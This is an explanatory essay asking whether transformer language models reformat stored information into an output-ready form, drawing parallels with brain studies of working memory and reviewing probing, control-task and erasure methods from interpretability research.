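# Whether language models convert stored information into an output-ready form before they produce a token or action

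## What would it mean for a language model to reformat stored information?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can often recover facts about the text from these states that the next token does not reveal. The question is whether the model stores such facts in one form and then converts them into the form its output needs.

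The idea comes from brain imaging. In *Neural population dynamics of human working memory* (Li and Curtis, 2023), people remembered the position of a briefly shown dot for 12 seconds and then looked toward it. While they waited, activity in the primary visual cortex spread from the dot's position toward the centre of gaze. Li and Curtis suggest that this may reflect a recoding of what people saw into "a format most proximal to the demands of the task".

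Applying this idea to transformers, the network design behind most current language models, requires defining it in terms of their own parts, because they have no visual cortex or waiting period.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Its value after a given layer is that layer's hidden state. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

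Two kinds of layer add to the hidden state at each position. An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head carries information from earlier positions to the current one. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, applying a nonlinear function to the hidden state there and adding the result back.

The last layer is followed by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token *v*'s score, or logit, is the dot product of the final hidden state *h* with that token's row, ℓ(*v*) = *h* · *w*(*v*). The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

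A model can access earlier positions only through attention. At each layer, a head multiplies the hidden state at every position by two fixed matrices to get a key (*k* = *W_K h*) and a value (*v* = *W_V h*). It computes a query from the current position, scores it against each key, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies this sum by an output matrix *W_O*, and adds the result to the residual stream of the current position.

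The keys and values of earlier tokens do not depend on later tokens (*Lexico*, 2024), so ordinary inference computes them once, stores them, and reuses them at every later step. When a model generates its five-hundredth token, it uses the same keys and values for the third token that it used when generating the fourth.

### Where a conversion could take place

A transformer cannot literally do what the visual cortex appears to do, because its stored entries never change. The third token's entry, for example, stays the same while the model processes the next two hundred tokens. A conversion could therefore happen in only two places.

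A model can reformat stored information across the layers at a single token position. The hidden state after layer 20 is the hidden state after layer 5 plus what layers 6 to 20 added, and one of those layers may have written the same information again along different directions. Depth corresponds only loosely to time here. Sion (2026) warns in *Before the Choice*, a framework for studying how models represent possible futures, that layers index successive transformations and "not biological time".

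Reformatting can also happen when an attention head reads from an earlier position. Elhage and colleagues show that a head's work has two separable parts. The attention weights determine which positions the head reads from, and the product *W_O W_V* determines what it reads there and along which directions it writes the result. These directions can differ from the ones it reads. For example, a head can read a colour stored at an earlier position and write it at the current position along directions that favour colour words, leaving the earlier entry unchanged.

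The two routes can combine. Each layer computes its keys and values from the hidden state at that layer (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026), so a head deep in the network reads a more processed version of an earlier position than a head near the input does. The model may convert information at the earlier position and then move it to a later one, or move it first and convert it afterwards. Finding output-ready information at the last position does not show which of these occurred.

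### What counts as a format

The format of a piece of information is how a hidden state encodes it, and this determines which later components can read it. An attention head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the residual stream in a large model. The unembedding responds only to directions that its rows point along. Information outside the directions a component reads doesn't affect that component, even if a researcher can easily find it.

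Format therefore depends on both a vector and the components that read it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating every hidden state, and rotating every matrix that touches the hidden states to match, changes nearly all the model's numbers but leaves its behavior exactly the same. So a change in the numbers alone does not mean that the format has changed. Reformatting means that some step takes information in one format and writes it in another, and that the output depends on that step. Curtis also used "reformatting" for the brain result, in a university release that Medical Xpress (2023) carried. Readout means that later components use the information to determine the output.

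The components that read a hidden state also differ in what they can extract from it. The unembedding can only weight the entries and add them up. Suppose a model marked "red" by giving two entries the same sign and "blue" by giving them opposite signs. No weighted sum of the two entries separates the colours, but a feed-forward layer can separate them because it is nonlinear. The colour would then be stored in a format that the feed-forward layer can use but the unembedding cannot.

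A neural network may well contain several formats at once. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for a single format of representation and allows for multiple formats and multiple vehicles, the internal structures that carry the content. A claim about reformatting has to specify which information it concerns and which component reads it.

### Present, usable, used

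Separate evidence is needed to show that the information is present, that it is in a usable format, and that the model uses it, although it is easy to assume that each claim follows from the one before.

Information is present in a hidden state if some procedure can recover it, which is an easy standard to meet. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, gave three vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object. Linear classifiers trained on the residual stream recovered almost every property of the scene with near-ceiling accuracy, including the colours of background objects that the question never mentioned, though the target's position was harder to recover. The logits of "yes" and "no" carried mainly information that alters the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the image. But when the researchers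 used more of the top logits, they could again predict the target's size and material, even where the question had mentioned neither, so even the output scores can carry information that plays no part in the answer.

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, takes the success of a linear classifier to mean that a single linear unit downstream could read the information. But the model may contain no later component that does so. The format is usable by that model only if some later component responds to the directions the classifier uses.

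To say that a model uses information is to make a causal claim. The philosopher Harding's Use Criterion, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that the system use the information in a pattern of activations to perform the task. Researchers can test this by changing the information inside the model and checking whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports tests of this kind in small models that process strings of brackets. Classifiers could decode nesting depth, distance within the nesting structure, and the top of the stack, which is the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse. Deleting directions and cutting a link are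 different operations, so the two results are not fully comparable. The models could do without the directions from which depth was decoded, though a second copy of depth might survive outside them.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tries to measure the gap between the information a model has available and the information it uses. Let *V* be the true answer, *H* the hidden state at the position where the model answers, and *Y* the model's choice among the candidates. The available information is the mutual information I(*V*; *H*), and the used information is I(*V*; *Y*). The routing efficiency, η = I(*V*; *Y*) / I(*V*; *H*), lies between 0 and 1. When η is far below 1, most of the information about the answer in the hidden state does not reach the output.

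The ratio is a useful summary, but it doesn't measure format. Mutual information stays the same under any reversible re-encoding of *H*, so I(*V*; *H*) can be the same whether the hidden state holds the answer in directions that the unembedding reads or in directions that nothing reads. A low η could come from an unusable format, or just as easily from a readable signal that a competing signal outweighs.

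### A weak thesis and a strong one

In one sense, language models must convert information. Every forward pass (a run from input tokens to probabilities) begins with embeddings and ends in logits, so the model has to turn information about the input into scores for the next token at some point. We call this claim the weak thesis.

The weak thesis is true of every transformer, including one with no layers. Elhage and colleagues analyse such a model, which multiplies the embedding directly by the unembedding. The best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Because it carries nothing over from earlier positions, nobody would compare it with working memory.

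The strong thesis is that a model holds a piece of information in one identifiable format, that an identifiable step converts it into another, and that the output depends on the converted version. This would be false if the information entered the hidden state in output-ready form from the start. It would also be false if the information were spread over many overlapping formats, as Mallory's pluralism allows, with no single step responsible for the conversion, or if the conversion took place but the output depended on some other route. The architecture rules out none of these possibilities, so the strong thesis has to be tested empirically, and it may well hold for one task and fail for another.

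Sion similarly separates the content of a representation, the processing that builds or transforms it, and its causal role in guiding the choice in research on prospection. Sion also notes that the complete input to a deterministic model constrains all later activations. A conversion therefore adds no new information about the input. It can change only how the model organises the existing information and what later components can do with it.

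### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a residual stream has two entries, axis 1 and axis 2, and the vocabulary has two words. Earlier layers have stored an object's colour on axis 1, as +1 for red and −1 for blue, and axis 2 holds 0. The unembedding row for "red" is (0, +2) and the row for "blue" is (0, −2), so the unembedding uses only axis 2. For simplicity, the example omits biases and the normalisation of the hidden state, as Elhage and colleagues also do.

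For a red object, the hidden state is (1, 0). Both logits are 0, so each word has probability 0.5. A layer then adds the value on axis 1 to the value on axis 2. The hidden state becomes (1, 1), the logits become +2 and −2, and the probability of "red" is e² / (e² + e⁻²), or about 0.98.

| Stored colour | Stage | Hidden state | Logit of "red" | Logit of "blue" | Probability of "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
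| Red | Before the copy | (+1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue | Before the copy | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red | After the copy | (+1, +1) | +2 | −2 | 0.98 |
| Blue | After the copy | (−1, −1) | −2 | +2 | 0.02 |

A probe, meaning a simple classifier that predicts the colour from the hidden state, needs only the sign of axis 1. It is always right both before and after the copy, so its accuracy does not reveal the copy, which is the one event that mattered for the output. A probe on axis 2 would go from chance to perfect accuracy. If red and blue are equally common, the hidden state carries one bit about the colour throughout. The model chooses the higher-scoring word and breaks ties at random. Its choice carries no information about the colour before the copy and one bit after it, so η goes from 0 to 1.

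The old copy on axis 1 survives because layers add to the residual stream. A layer could remove the copy by writing the negative of what it reads, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. If the layer had also added −1 to axis 1, the hidden state would be (0, 1) and the output would be identical, but the probe on axis 1 would drop to chance. Whether the old copy survives therefore does not show whether a conversion took place. Leftover copies are probably common, since residual connections tend to inhibit the compression of information, as Fedzechkina and colleagues note.

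Changing the numbers by hand shows where the model uses the colour. Flipping axis 1 from +1 to −1 after the copy leaves "red" at 0.98, while flipping axis 2 instead lowers it to 0.02. Flipping axis 1 before the copy also lowers "red" to 0.02, because the layer then copies the −1 to axis 2. Axis 1 holds the same value before and after the copy, but the output depends on it only before the copy.

The same arithmetic works across positions. Suppose position 3 holds the red object as (1, 0) and the model must answer at position 9, where the hidden state is (0, 0). An attention head that reads axis 1 and writes to axis 2, with all its attention on position 3, changes position 9 to (0, 1) and gives "red" a probability of 0.98. If half the attention goes to a position that holds nothing, position 9 becomes (0, 0.5), the logits are +1 and −1, and the probability of "red" is only 0.88. Position 3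 holds (1, 0) throughout, so a probe there would give the same result at every stage.

Real models can show the mismatch between axis 1 and axis 2, at least early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested saved checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B on phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". By training step 512, a probe on the final hidden state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly. The model's own unembedding still chose between the two verb forms at chance, as did the best unembedding taken from other intermediate checkpoints. Probes given only the prompt tokens also stayed near chance, so surface wording does not explain the hidden-state probe's accuracy.

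He et al. give the same explanation as in the toy case: the hidden state separated the two answers along a direction that did not yet align with the difference between their unembedding rows. Training can fix this mismatch by changing the hidden states, the unembedding, or both. During a single forward pass the weights are fixed, so some layer or head has to change the hidden state.

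## What do brain recordings show about memories changing toward action?

In Li and Curtis's experiment, participants looked at a fixed point while a dot appeared for 500 milliseconds, 12 degrees of visual angle away in one of 32 directions. They kept looking at the point through a 12-second wait, called the delay period, and then responded with a saccade, a fast eye movement.

Li and Curtis recorded brain activity with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They compared the primary visual cortex (V1), where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, with other visual areas such as V2, V3 and the higher-level V3AB, and with areas in the parietal and frontal lobes.

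### Testing a decoder at another moment

Researchers use decoders on brain activity much as they use probes on hidden states. Li and Curtis trained linear decoders to predict the dot's direction from voxel activity at one moment and tested each decoder at every other moment. If a decoder trained at 3 seconds also works at 10 seconds, the two moments share at least part of a code. Poor performance at 10 seconds could mean that the code changed or only that the signal weakened.

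To tell these apart, they compared each result with two others. They counted the code as changing only if the decoder trained at 3 seconds and tested at 10 did worse than both the decoder trained and tested at 3 and the decoder trained and tested at 10. A signal that had only faded would hurt every decoder tested at 10 seconds, including the one trained at 10 seconds.

They found that decoders beat chance in every visual and parietal area, even when the training and testing times differed. In most of these areas, including V1, decoders still transferred poorly between some pairs of times. Both results can be true because one part of the activity can stay the same while another part changes.

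### Measuring the angle between two codes

Li and Curtis then measured how much the code changed in each area. The activity of *n* voxels at one moment is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. They sorted the dot's directions into eight groups, averaged the activity for each group, and used principal component analysis to find the two axes in this space along which the eight averages differed most. These axes span a plane, the subspace that best separates the remembered locations. They computed separate planes for the early, middle and late parts of the delay.

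Principal angles measure how far apart two such planes are. If the columns of *W_E* are the two early directions and the columns of *W_L* are the two late ones, the singular values of *W_E*ᵀ*W_L* are the cosines of the two principal angles. Suppose the early plane uses only voxels 1 and 2. If the late plane uses the same two voxels, both angles are 0°. If it uses voxels 3 and 4, both angles are 90°, and a decoder that reads only voxels 1 and 2 gets no information from the late plane. If the late plane keeps voxel 1 but replaces voxel 2 with an equal mix of voxels 2 and 3, the singular values are 1 and 1/√2, so the angles are 0° and 45°.

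Noise alone produces some angle, since two samples of the same activity never give exactly the same plane. Li and Curtis therefore resampled trials from a single time window to get a baseline. The angles between the early and late planes were larger than this baseline, and largest in early visual cortex. Higher visual areas and parietal cortex changed less. Two frontal areas showed no significant change, but the decoders made larger errors there, so a change would have been harder to detect.

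The eight locations could rotate within the same plane, which would cause decoding errors but leave the principal angle at 0°. Li and Curtis looked for such rotation and did not find it. They concluded that different groups of neurons carried the location at different times.

### Where the activity went

An angle shows that the code changed but not what it changed into. To find out, Li and Curtis turned the voxel responses into a map of activity across the visual field. Each voxel in these areas responds mostly to one patch of the visual field, called its population receptive field, which they had mapped in a separate session. For each point *i* in the visual field, they computed a weighted average of the voxel responses, *a*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*v*, *i*) *r*(*v*) / Σ *w*(*v*, *i*), where *r*(*v*) is the response of voxel *v* and the weight *w*(*v*, *i*) is larger when *i* is closer to the centre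 of that voxel's patch.

In V1, the picture began as a narrow bump at the dot's location. After about 4.5 seconds the bump declined and activity spread inward along the line between the dot and the fovea, the centre of gaze. Intermediate locations peaked next and the foveal ones last. By the end of the delay, activity was highest near the fovea, with a tail extending toward the dot. In V3AB the peak stayed at the dot's location throughout.

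These details come from the 2023 preprint. The abstract of the published article, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Memory's Future Focus*, reports the same pattern but interprets it more firmly, describing the inward spread as a vector along the path of the coming saccade. In the preprint, Li and Curtis offered the planned path as one possible explanation. They also suggested that V1 might reflect the two simultaneous demands of holding gaze at the centre and remembering a distant spot, an explanation that requires no movement plan.

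Six of the participants also took part in a control experiment, in which they did a task at the centre of the screen while a checkerboard flickered for 12.5 seconds where the dots had appeared in the main experiment. V1 responded at the checkerboard's location, and the response died away without spreading inward. This makes it unlikely that the spread in the main experiment is just how V1's response to any peripheral stimulus decays. The control is limited, though, because the checkerboard stayed on the screen whereas the dot vanished. The checkerboard's location could also be decoded only early on, which left little chance of observing a late change in the code.

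### A memory, a plan or feedback

The main difficulty is that participants only ever had to look to the remembered location. A line from the fovea to the dot could therefore represent the coming saccade, but it could also come from attention spread between the two points.

fMRI is also slow. Kwak and Curtis (2022), in *Unveiling the abstract format of mnemonic representations*, allowed about 4 seconds for blood flow to follow neural activity. By the same allowance, a change that appears in the V1 signal 4.5 seconds into the delay may reflect neural activity from its first second or so. The gradual spread may therefore partly be the response to the dot fading while another signal, present almost from the start, remains.

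Li and Curtis thought the late V1 activity might be feedback from higher areas because V1's response around the dot's direction widened over time. The response was at first narrower than V3AB's, as expected from V1's small receptive fields, but later became just as wide. Feedback from areas with larger receptive fields would widen the response in this way.

Recordings from separate layers of monkey V1 fit this explanation. In *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory*, van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema (2017) found signs of top-down input in the superficial layers and layer 5 during memory delays. A visual mask erased the memory activity, but the activity later returned, which suggests that some other area could restore it. *Neural synchrony between prefrontal and visual cortex supports visual working memory* reports that, in people performing memory-guided saccades,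 15–25 Hz rhythms were stronger in visual cortex throughout the delay and, to a lesser extent, in prefrontal cortex. The stronger rhythms show that visual cortex stayed involved, but not what format the memory was in or which area was driving the other.

If the late activity is feedback, V1 may never convert one code into the other. The early bump would come from the eyes and the later line from higher areas, and the line would become visible as the bump faded. Decoding would still show a changing code, but any conversion would have happened elsewhere, and V1 would have received the result.

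### Looking somewhere other than the cue

Experiments have separated memory from movement by training monkeys to make a saccade to somewhere other than the cue's position. Early work compared saccades toward a cue with saccades to the opposite side, and found that most direction-selective delay activity in prefrontal cortex reflected the cue's position rather than the saccade's direction. That work used only two cue positions, as *Functions of delay-period activity in the prefrontal cortex and mnemonic scotomas revisited* notes. Takeda and Funahashi then used four cue positions and trained monkeys to make a saccade 90° clockwise from the cue. They compared each neuron's preferred direction in this task with its preferred direction in the ordinary task, where the saccade goes to the cue. According to *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, 86% of the direction-selective delay activity encoded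 the cue's position and 13% encoded the saccade's direction.

The same laboratory's population analysis gives a different impression. A population vector is the sum of one arrow per neuron. Each arrow points in the neuron's preferred direction and is longer when the neuron fires more. In the rotated task, this vector first pointed toward the cue, then gradually turned toward the saccade. *Thalamic mediodorsal nucleus and its participation in spatial working memory processes* reports that the turn began 1.5 seconds into the delay for prefrontal neurons and 0.5 seconds into the delay for neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus, a deeper structure connected with prefrontal cortex.

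The vector can turn without any neuron changing what it encodes. Suppose one group of neurons has arrows that add up toward the cue, and another has arrows that add up toward the saccade, 90° away. If the first total is three times the second, the combined vector points about 18° from the cue. If the ratio reverses, it points about 72° from the cue. The vector turns more than 50° only because the balance of firing between the groups shifts. So the population signal can move toward the action even if most neurons encode the cue, and this movement alone is weak evidence for a conversion.

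Sajad, Sadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Transition from Target to Gaze Coding in Primate Frontal Eye Field*, looked for intermediate codes more directly. They recorded 74 neurons in the frontal eye field, a part of the frontal cortex that helps control gaze, in two monkeys that looked toward a briefly flashed target after a delay of 450 to 1,500 milliseconds. They used the monkeys' mistakes rather than instructing them to look elsewhere. The variable part of the error averaged about 6 degrees, so the target's position and the final gaze position differed enough to compare.

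For each neuron, they tested whether the target position, the final gaze position, or one of a series of points in between best predicted its firing on trials left out of the fit. The first visual responses fitted the target best. During the delay, the best fit moved gradually toward the final gaze position but did not reach it. This shift was clearest in neurons that responded to both the target and the movement. The rest of the change was abrupt and appeared in a different set of neurons, which fired for the movement and were silent during the delay.

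This is among the clearest evidence for a gradual change, but Sajad and colleagues suggested an alternative explanation, that errors accumulate in memory over the delay. If the remembered location drifts and the monkey looks at the drifted location, activity late in the delay will predict the gaze better than it predicts the target's location, even though the memory's format hasn't changed. Drift would not explain the final jump to a separate group of neurons as easily.

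More recently, *Robust encoding of stimulus–response mapping by neurons in visual cortex* (Jonikaitis, Xia and Moore, 2025) applied the same idea to visual cortex. Two monkeys were trained on two tasks that both required remembering a cue's location. After a delay, two targets appeared, one of them at the cued location. The monkey had to look at that target in the Look task and at the other one in the Avoid task. Only the Look task let the monkey prepare a particular eye movement during the delay. On occasional trials with a single target, the monkeys responded faster to the cued location than to the opposite one in the Look task and slower in the Avoid task, which confirmed the difference in preparation.

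Jonikaitis and colleagues recorded from V4, a mid-level visual area. While the cue was visible, the neurons' preferences across locations were almost identical in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.99. Late in the delay the correlation was −0.36, so neurons that fired more in the Look task when the remembered cue was in their receptive field tended to fire less for that cue in the Avoid task. When the monkeys made errors, the correlation became positive (0.22), as expected if the monkeys had sometimes applied the wrong rule.

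Decoders gave a similar result. Those trained and tested on the same task picked the cued location over the opposite one in 59.4% of Look trials and 57.7% of Avoid trials (chance is 50%). A decoder trained on Look trials scored 45.1% on Avoid trials, so it picked the wrong location more often than not. V4 activity therefore contained the cue's location in both tasks, but a decoder trained on one task would have misread it in the other.

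Temporarily inactivating part of the frontal eye field reduced the delay activity in V4, which strengthens the case that feedback from areas that control movement contributes to it. Attention could still account for much of the pattern, because a monkey preparing to look away from a place probably also attends to it less. Jonikaitis and colleagues cite earlier work in which memory activity in V1 did not appear to depend on the rule. Their result therefore supports the claim that visual areas can reflect an intended response, but it doesn't establish what the line in V1 means.

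### When people can plan the response

Henderson, Rademaker and Serences (2022), in *Flexible utilization of spatial- and motor-based codes for the storage of visuo-spatial information*, gave people the same thing to remember but varied whether they could plan their response. Six participants remembered a dot's position for 16 seconds, then saw a disk with a light half and a dark half and pressed a button with the left or right index finger to indicate which half the dot had been on. Early in the delay, they saw a preview of the disk. On some trials the preview matched the final disk, so participants could work out the button press and forget the exact position. On the others, the final disk had a new, random orientation, so they had to keep the position in mind.

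Decoders recovered the dot's position from early visual cortex less accurately when participants could plan the press. Decoders could predict the coming press from motor, premotor and somatosensory cortex only in this condition. A decoder trained on activity during actual button presses also worked on delay activity in these areas, so the delay activity resembled that of a real movement. Consistent with this, participants responded in 0.57 seconds on average when they could plan and 1.08 seconds when they could not.

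Poorer decoding in visual cortex could mean that the position was in a different format or that there was less information about it. Henderson and colleagues trained and tested decoders within each condition, so the decoders could learn a new format if there was one. The difference remained, so visual cortex held less information about the position. The action code appeared in other areas, so the change was mostly in which areas held which information. The action code also contains much less information than the memory, since the choice of finger is one bit and the position is an angle. Decoders still beat chance in early visual cortex when participants could plan, so some information about the position remained there, either because some people missed the preview on some trials or because the brain keeps a visual copy even when it isn't needed.

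The condition with a plan was also easier, which could itself affect brain activity. In *Neural Evidence for Different Types of Position Coding Strategies*, Purg, Starc and colleagues (2022) describe an early fMRI study that found more activity in the frontal eye fields when people could plan a saccade, and a later study that found no such difference after matching the tasks for difficulty. In their own experiment, which used a joystick response, they varied predictability and difficulty separately. Motor and premotor areas were more active when the response was predictable, and parietal areas were more active when it was unpredictable. These activity levels don't show what the activity encoded, but they make difficulty a less likely explanation for Henderson and colleagues' result.

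Boettcher, Gresch and colleagues (2021), in *Output planning at the input stage in visual working memory*, asked when the plan forms. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp and can track changes within fractions of a second. Participants remembered the tilt of a coloured bar and reproduced it 2 or 4 seconds later, using the left hand if it leaned left and the right hand if it leaned right. The side of the screen where the bar appeared was unrelated to its tilt, so the experimenters could track the visual memory and the choice of hand separately.

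Activity linked to the hand needed for the response appeared over motor cortex 400 to 800 milliseconds after the bars appeared. The timing was about the same whether the delay was going to last 2 or 4 seconds. A slower build-up followed, timed to when participants expected to respond. No such signal appeared when participants looked at tilted bars without a memory task, so the tilt alone did not cause it.

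In a second experiment, participants had to press buttons with both hands in the middle of the delay. The EEG sign of the planned hand appeared before this interruption, was absent during it and returned soon afterwards. Either the choice of hand survived in a form that the EEG measure did not detect, or participants worked it out again from the remembered tilt. In both experiments, the strength of the early signal predicted how people performed several seconds later. Boettcher and colleagues concluded that the brain forms a visual and a motor code together, rather than slowly turning a visual memory into a motor plan.

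### Changes that do not lead to an action

A memory can also change into a new format that isn't a movement plan. Kwak and Curtis had eleven people remember either the orientation of a striped grating or the direction of a cloud of moving dots, then reproduce it after 12 seconds by turning a dial. During the delay, a decoder trained on gratings could predict the direction of the dots, and vice versa. This transfer failed while people were looking at the stimuli, so the two kinds of image shared a format only in memory.

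Kwak and Curtis found that the remembered angle was stored as a line. When they projected the voxel activity into visual space, they saw a stripe at that angle for both gratings and dots. In a model of V1, the gratings themselves produced stripes at right angles to the observed ones, so the observed stripe was not left over from seeing the grating. The stripe also stayed stable through the delay. A line suits the task because it keeps only the angle, but it does not specify how to move a hand on a dial.

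In the same article, Kwak and Curtis thought that memory for a simple location would probably not be recoded, because no format simpler than its coordinates was available. Li and Curtis later found their strongest changes in that kind of memory. The need to make a saccade may change even a simple memory, or the inward spread may have a different cause from the recoding of gratings.

Later work has largely supported the claim that memory has its own format. Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, overlaid gratings with two kinds of pattern that strongly altered how visual cortex responded while people looked at them. When people held the gratings in memory, the same line appeared for both kinds of overlay. The journal's editors found the evidence for orientation compelling but wanted more work before extending it to visual memory in general. Critics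 had attributed such differences between seeing and remembering to the different tasks involved. Xu (2025), in *Transformed Visual Working Memory Representations in Human Occipitotemporal and Posterior Parietal Cortices*, removed that objection by comparing remembered objects with distractors shown during the same delay, and the codes still differed.

As with the rotated residual stream, a memory's neural code can change over time without taking on a meaningfully new format. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, analysed prefrontal recordings from four monkeys that remembered locations for later saccades. The code changed quickly while the animals processed and memorised the cue, settled later in the delay, and changed again around the response. Some neurons started or stopped carrying the location, and others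 changed which location they preferred. But the geometry of the code, meaning the pattern of similarities among the locations, stayed the same throughout. A decoder's failure to transfer between time points therefore cannot by itself show that the memory has moved closer to an action.

*Neural dynamics of visual working memory representation during sensory distraction* (Degutis, Weber and colleagues, 2025) extends part of Li and Curtis's finding to another dataset. It applies their subspace method to existing fMRI recordings of people who remembered the orientation of a grating for 13 seconds, sometimes with distracting images on the screen. Decoders trained at one point in the delay mostly worked well at others. Most exceptions came early in the delay and around its end, when people began to retrieve the answer. Simulations suggested that changes in noise were unlikely to have caused these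 exceptions. The results confirm that codes in human visual cortex can shift during a delay in a task without saccades, but the analysis did not test whether they shift toward the response.

### How early the action code appears

EEG shows the planned hand within a second, while fMRI shows changes only after several seconds. Much of this difference comes from the methods. Henderson and colleagues could first detect the planned button press about 4 seconds after the preview disk appeared, which is roughly the delay that blood flow adds, so their participants may have chosen a finger almost as soon as they could. The action signal then fell to chance just before the final disk appeared and rose again with the actual press, rather than building steadily toward the movement.

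The monkey recordings have no such lag, and they do show differences in timing. In the rotated task, the population vector began to turn a second earlier in the thalamus than in prefrontal cortex. In the frontal eye field, the shift toward the gaze position continued throughout the delay and ended with a jump at the movement. The timing of an action code therefore depends on the area and on how soon the animal can know the right action.

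The best-supported claim is that the intended use of a memory affects how the brain holds it. Henderson et al. and Jonikaitis et al. both kept the remembered location the same, changed what the subject would do with it, and found different activity. A code for the action also clearly often exists alongside the memory without replacing it. There is weaker evidence that the brain converts the memory code into the action code, because feedback, drifting memories and separate groups of neurons could each produce much of what the recordings show. Li and Curtis's V1 result is consistent with a conversion but does not demonstrate one. Demonstrating it would require changing the early code and checking that both the later code and the movement change with it, which is hard to do in a human brain and much easier in a language model.

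## Which measurements can show that a format has changed?

Researchers can study a format by reading a model's hidden states, or by changing them and running the model again. Probes are the simplest way to read hidden states.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe predicts a property of the text from a hidden state *h* by computing softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where *A* has one row and *b* has one offset for each possible label. Researchers keep the language model fixed, fit *A* and *b* to labelled examples, and measure accuracy on new examples. The unembedding does the same kind of calculation with a matrix that is already part of the model, rather than one fitted to the property.

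A probe can succeed because of what it has learned itself rather than how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

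Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model that predates the general use of transformers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra nonlinear layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer barely improved accuracy on the real tags but made the probe much better at memorising the random ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves it unclear whether a probe has relied on spurious features.

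Two layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises. Someone who compared only the accuracies might wrongly conclude that the second layer represents grammar less well than the first.

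Random tags are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task forces a word like "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, unlike in real language. Later work designed a control to test for a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat it.

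### Decodable information that the model ignores

Even a well-controlled probe can find information that the model doesn't need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 82.9% for the same kind of network trained on mixed tenses.

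Much of this information came from the networks' initial word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. The networks were simpler than transformers, but the result shows that a network trained on a task can keep information the task doesn't need.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by erasing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear classifier did much better than guessing the most common label. Then they checked how well BERT still predicted words. They also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison, because deleting any direction can do damage.

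Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random deletion lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could correctly tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the most common answer, but erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. BERT could see the word it was predicting in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%.

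They made these deletions just before BERT's word-prediction layer, so, as they note, an earlier part of the model may well have used the phrase boundaries. A conversion could leave this pattern, because the old version would still be decodable late in the network, after the layers that use it.

Erasure can also remove too much. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random dimensions was enough to reduce accuracy to 12.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces repeated deletion with two methods meant to remove the target information more precisely. A nonlinear layer may still be able to detect the property after everything a linear classifier can detect has been removed.

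### Testing a probe on another layer

Researchers can train a probe on one layer and test it on later ones, much as Li and Curtis tested their decoders across time. If the probe fails on a later layer but a new probe trained there succeeds, the information is still present but its layout has changed in some way.

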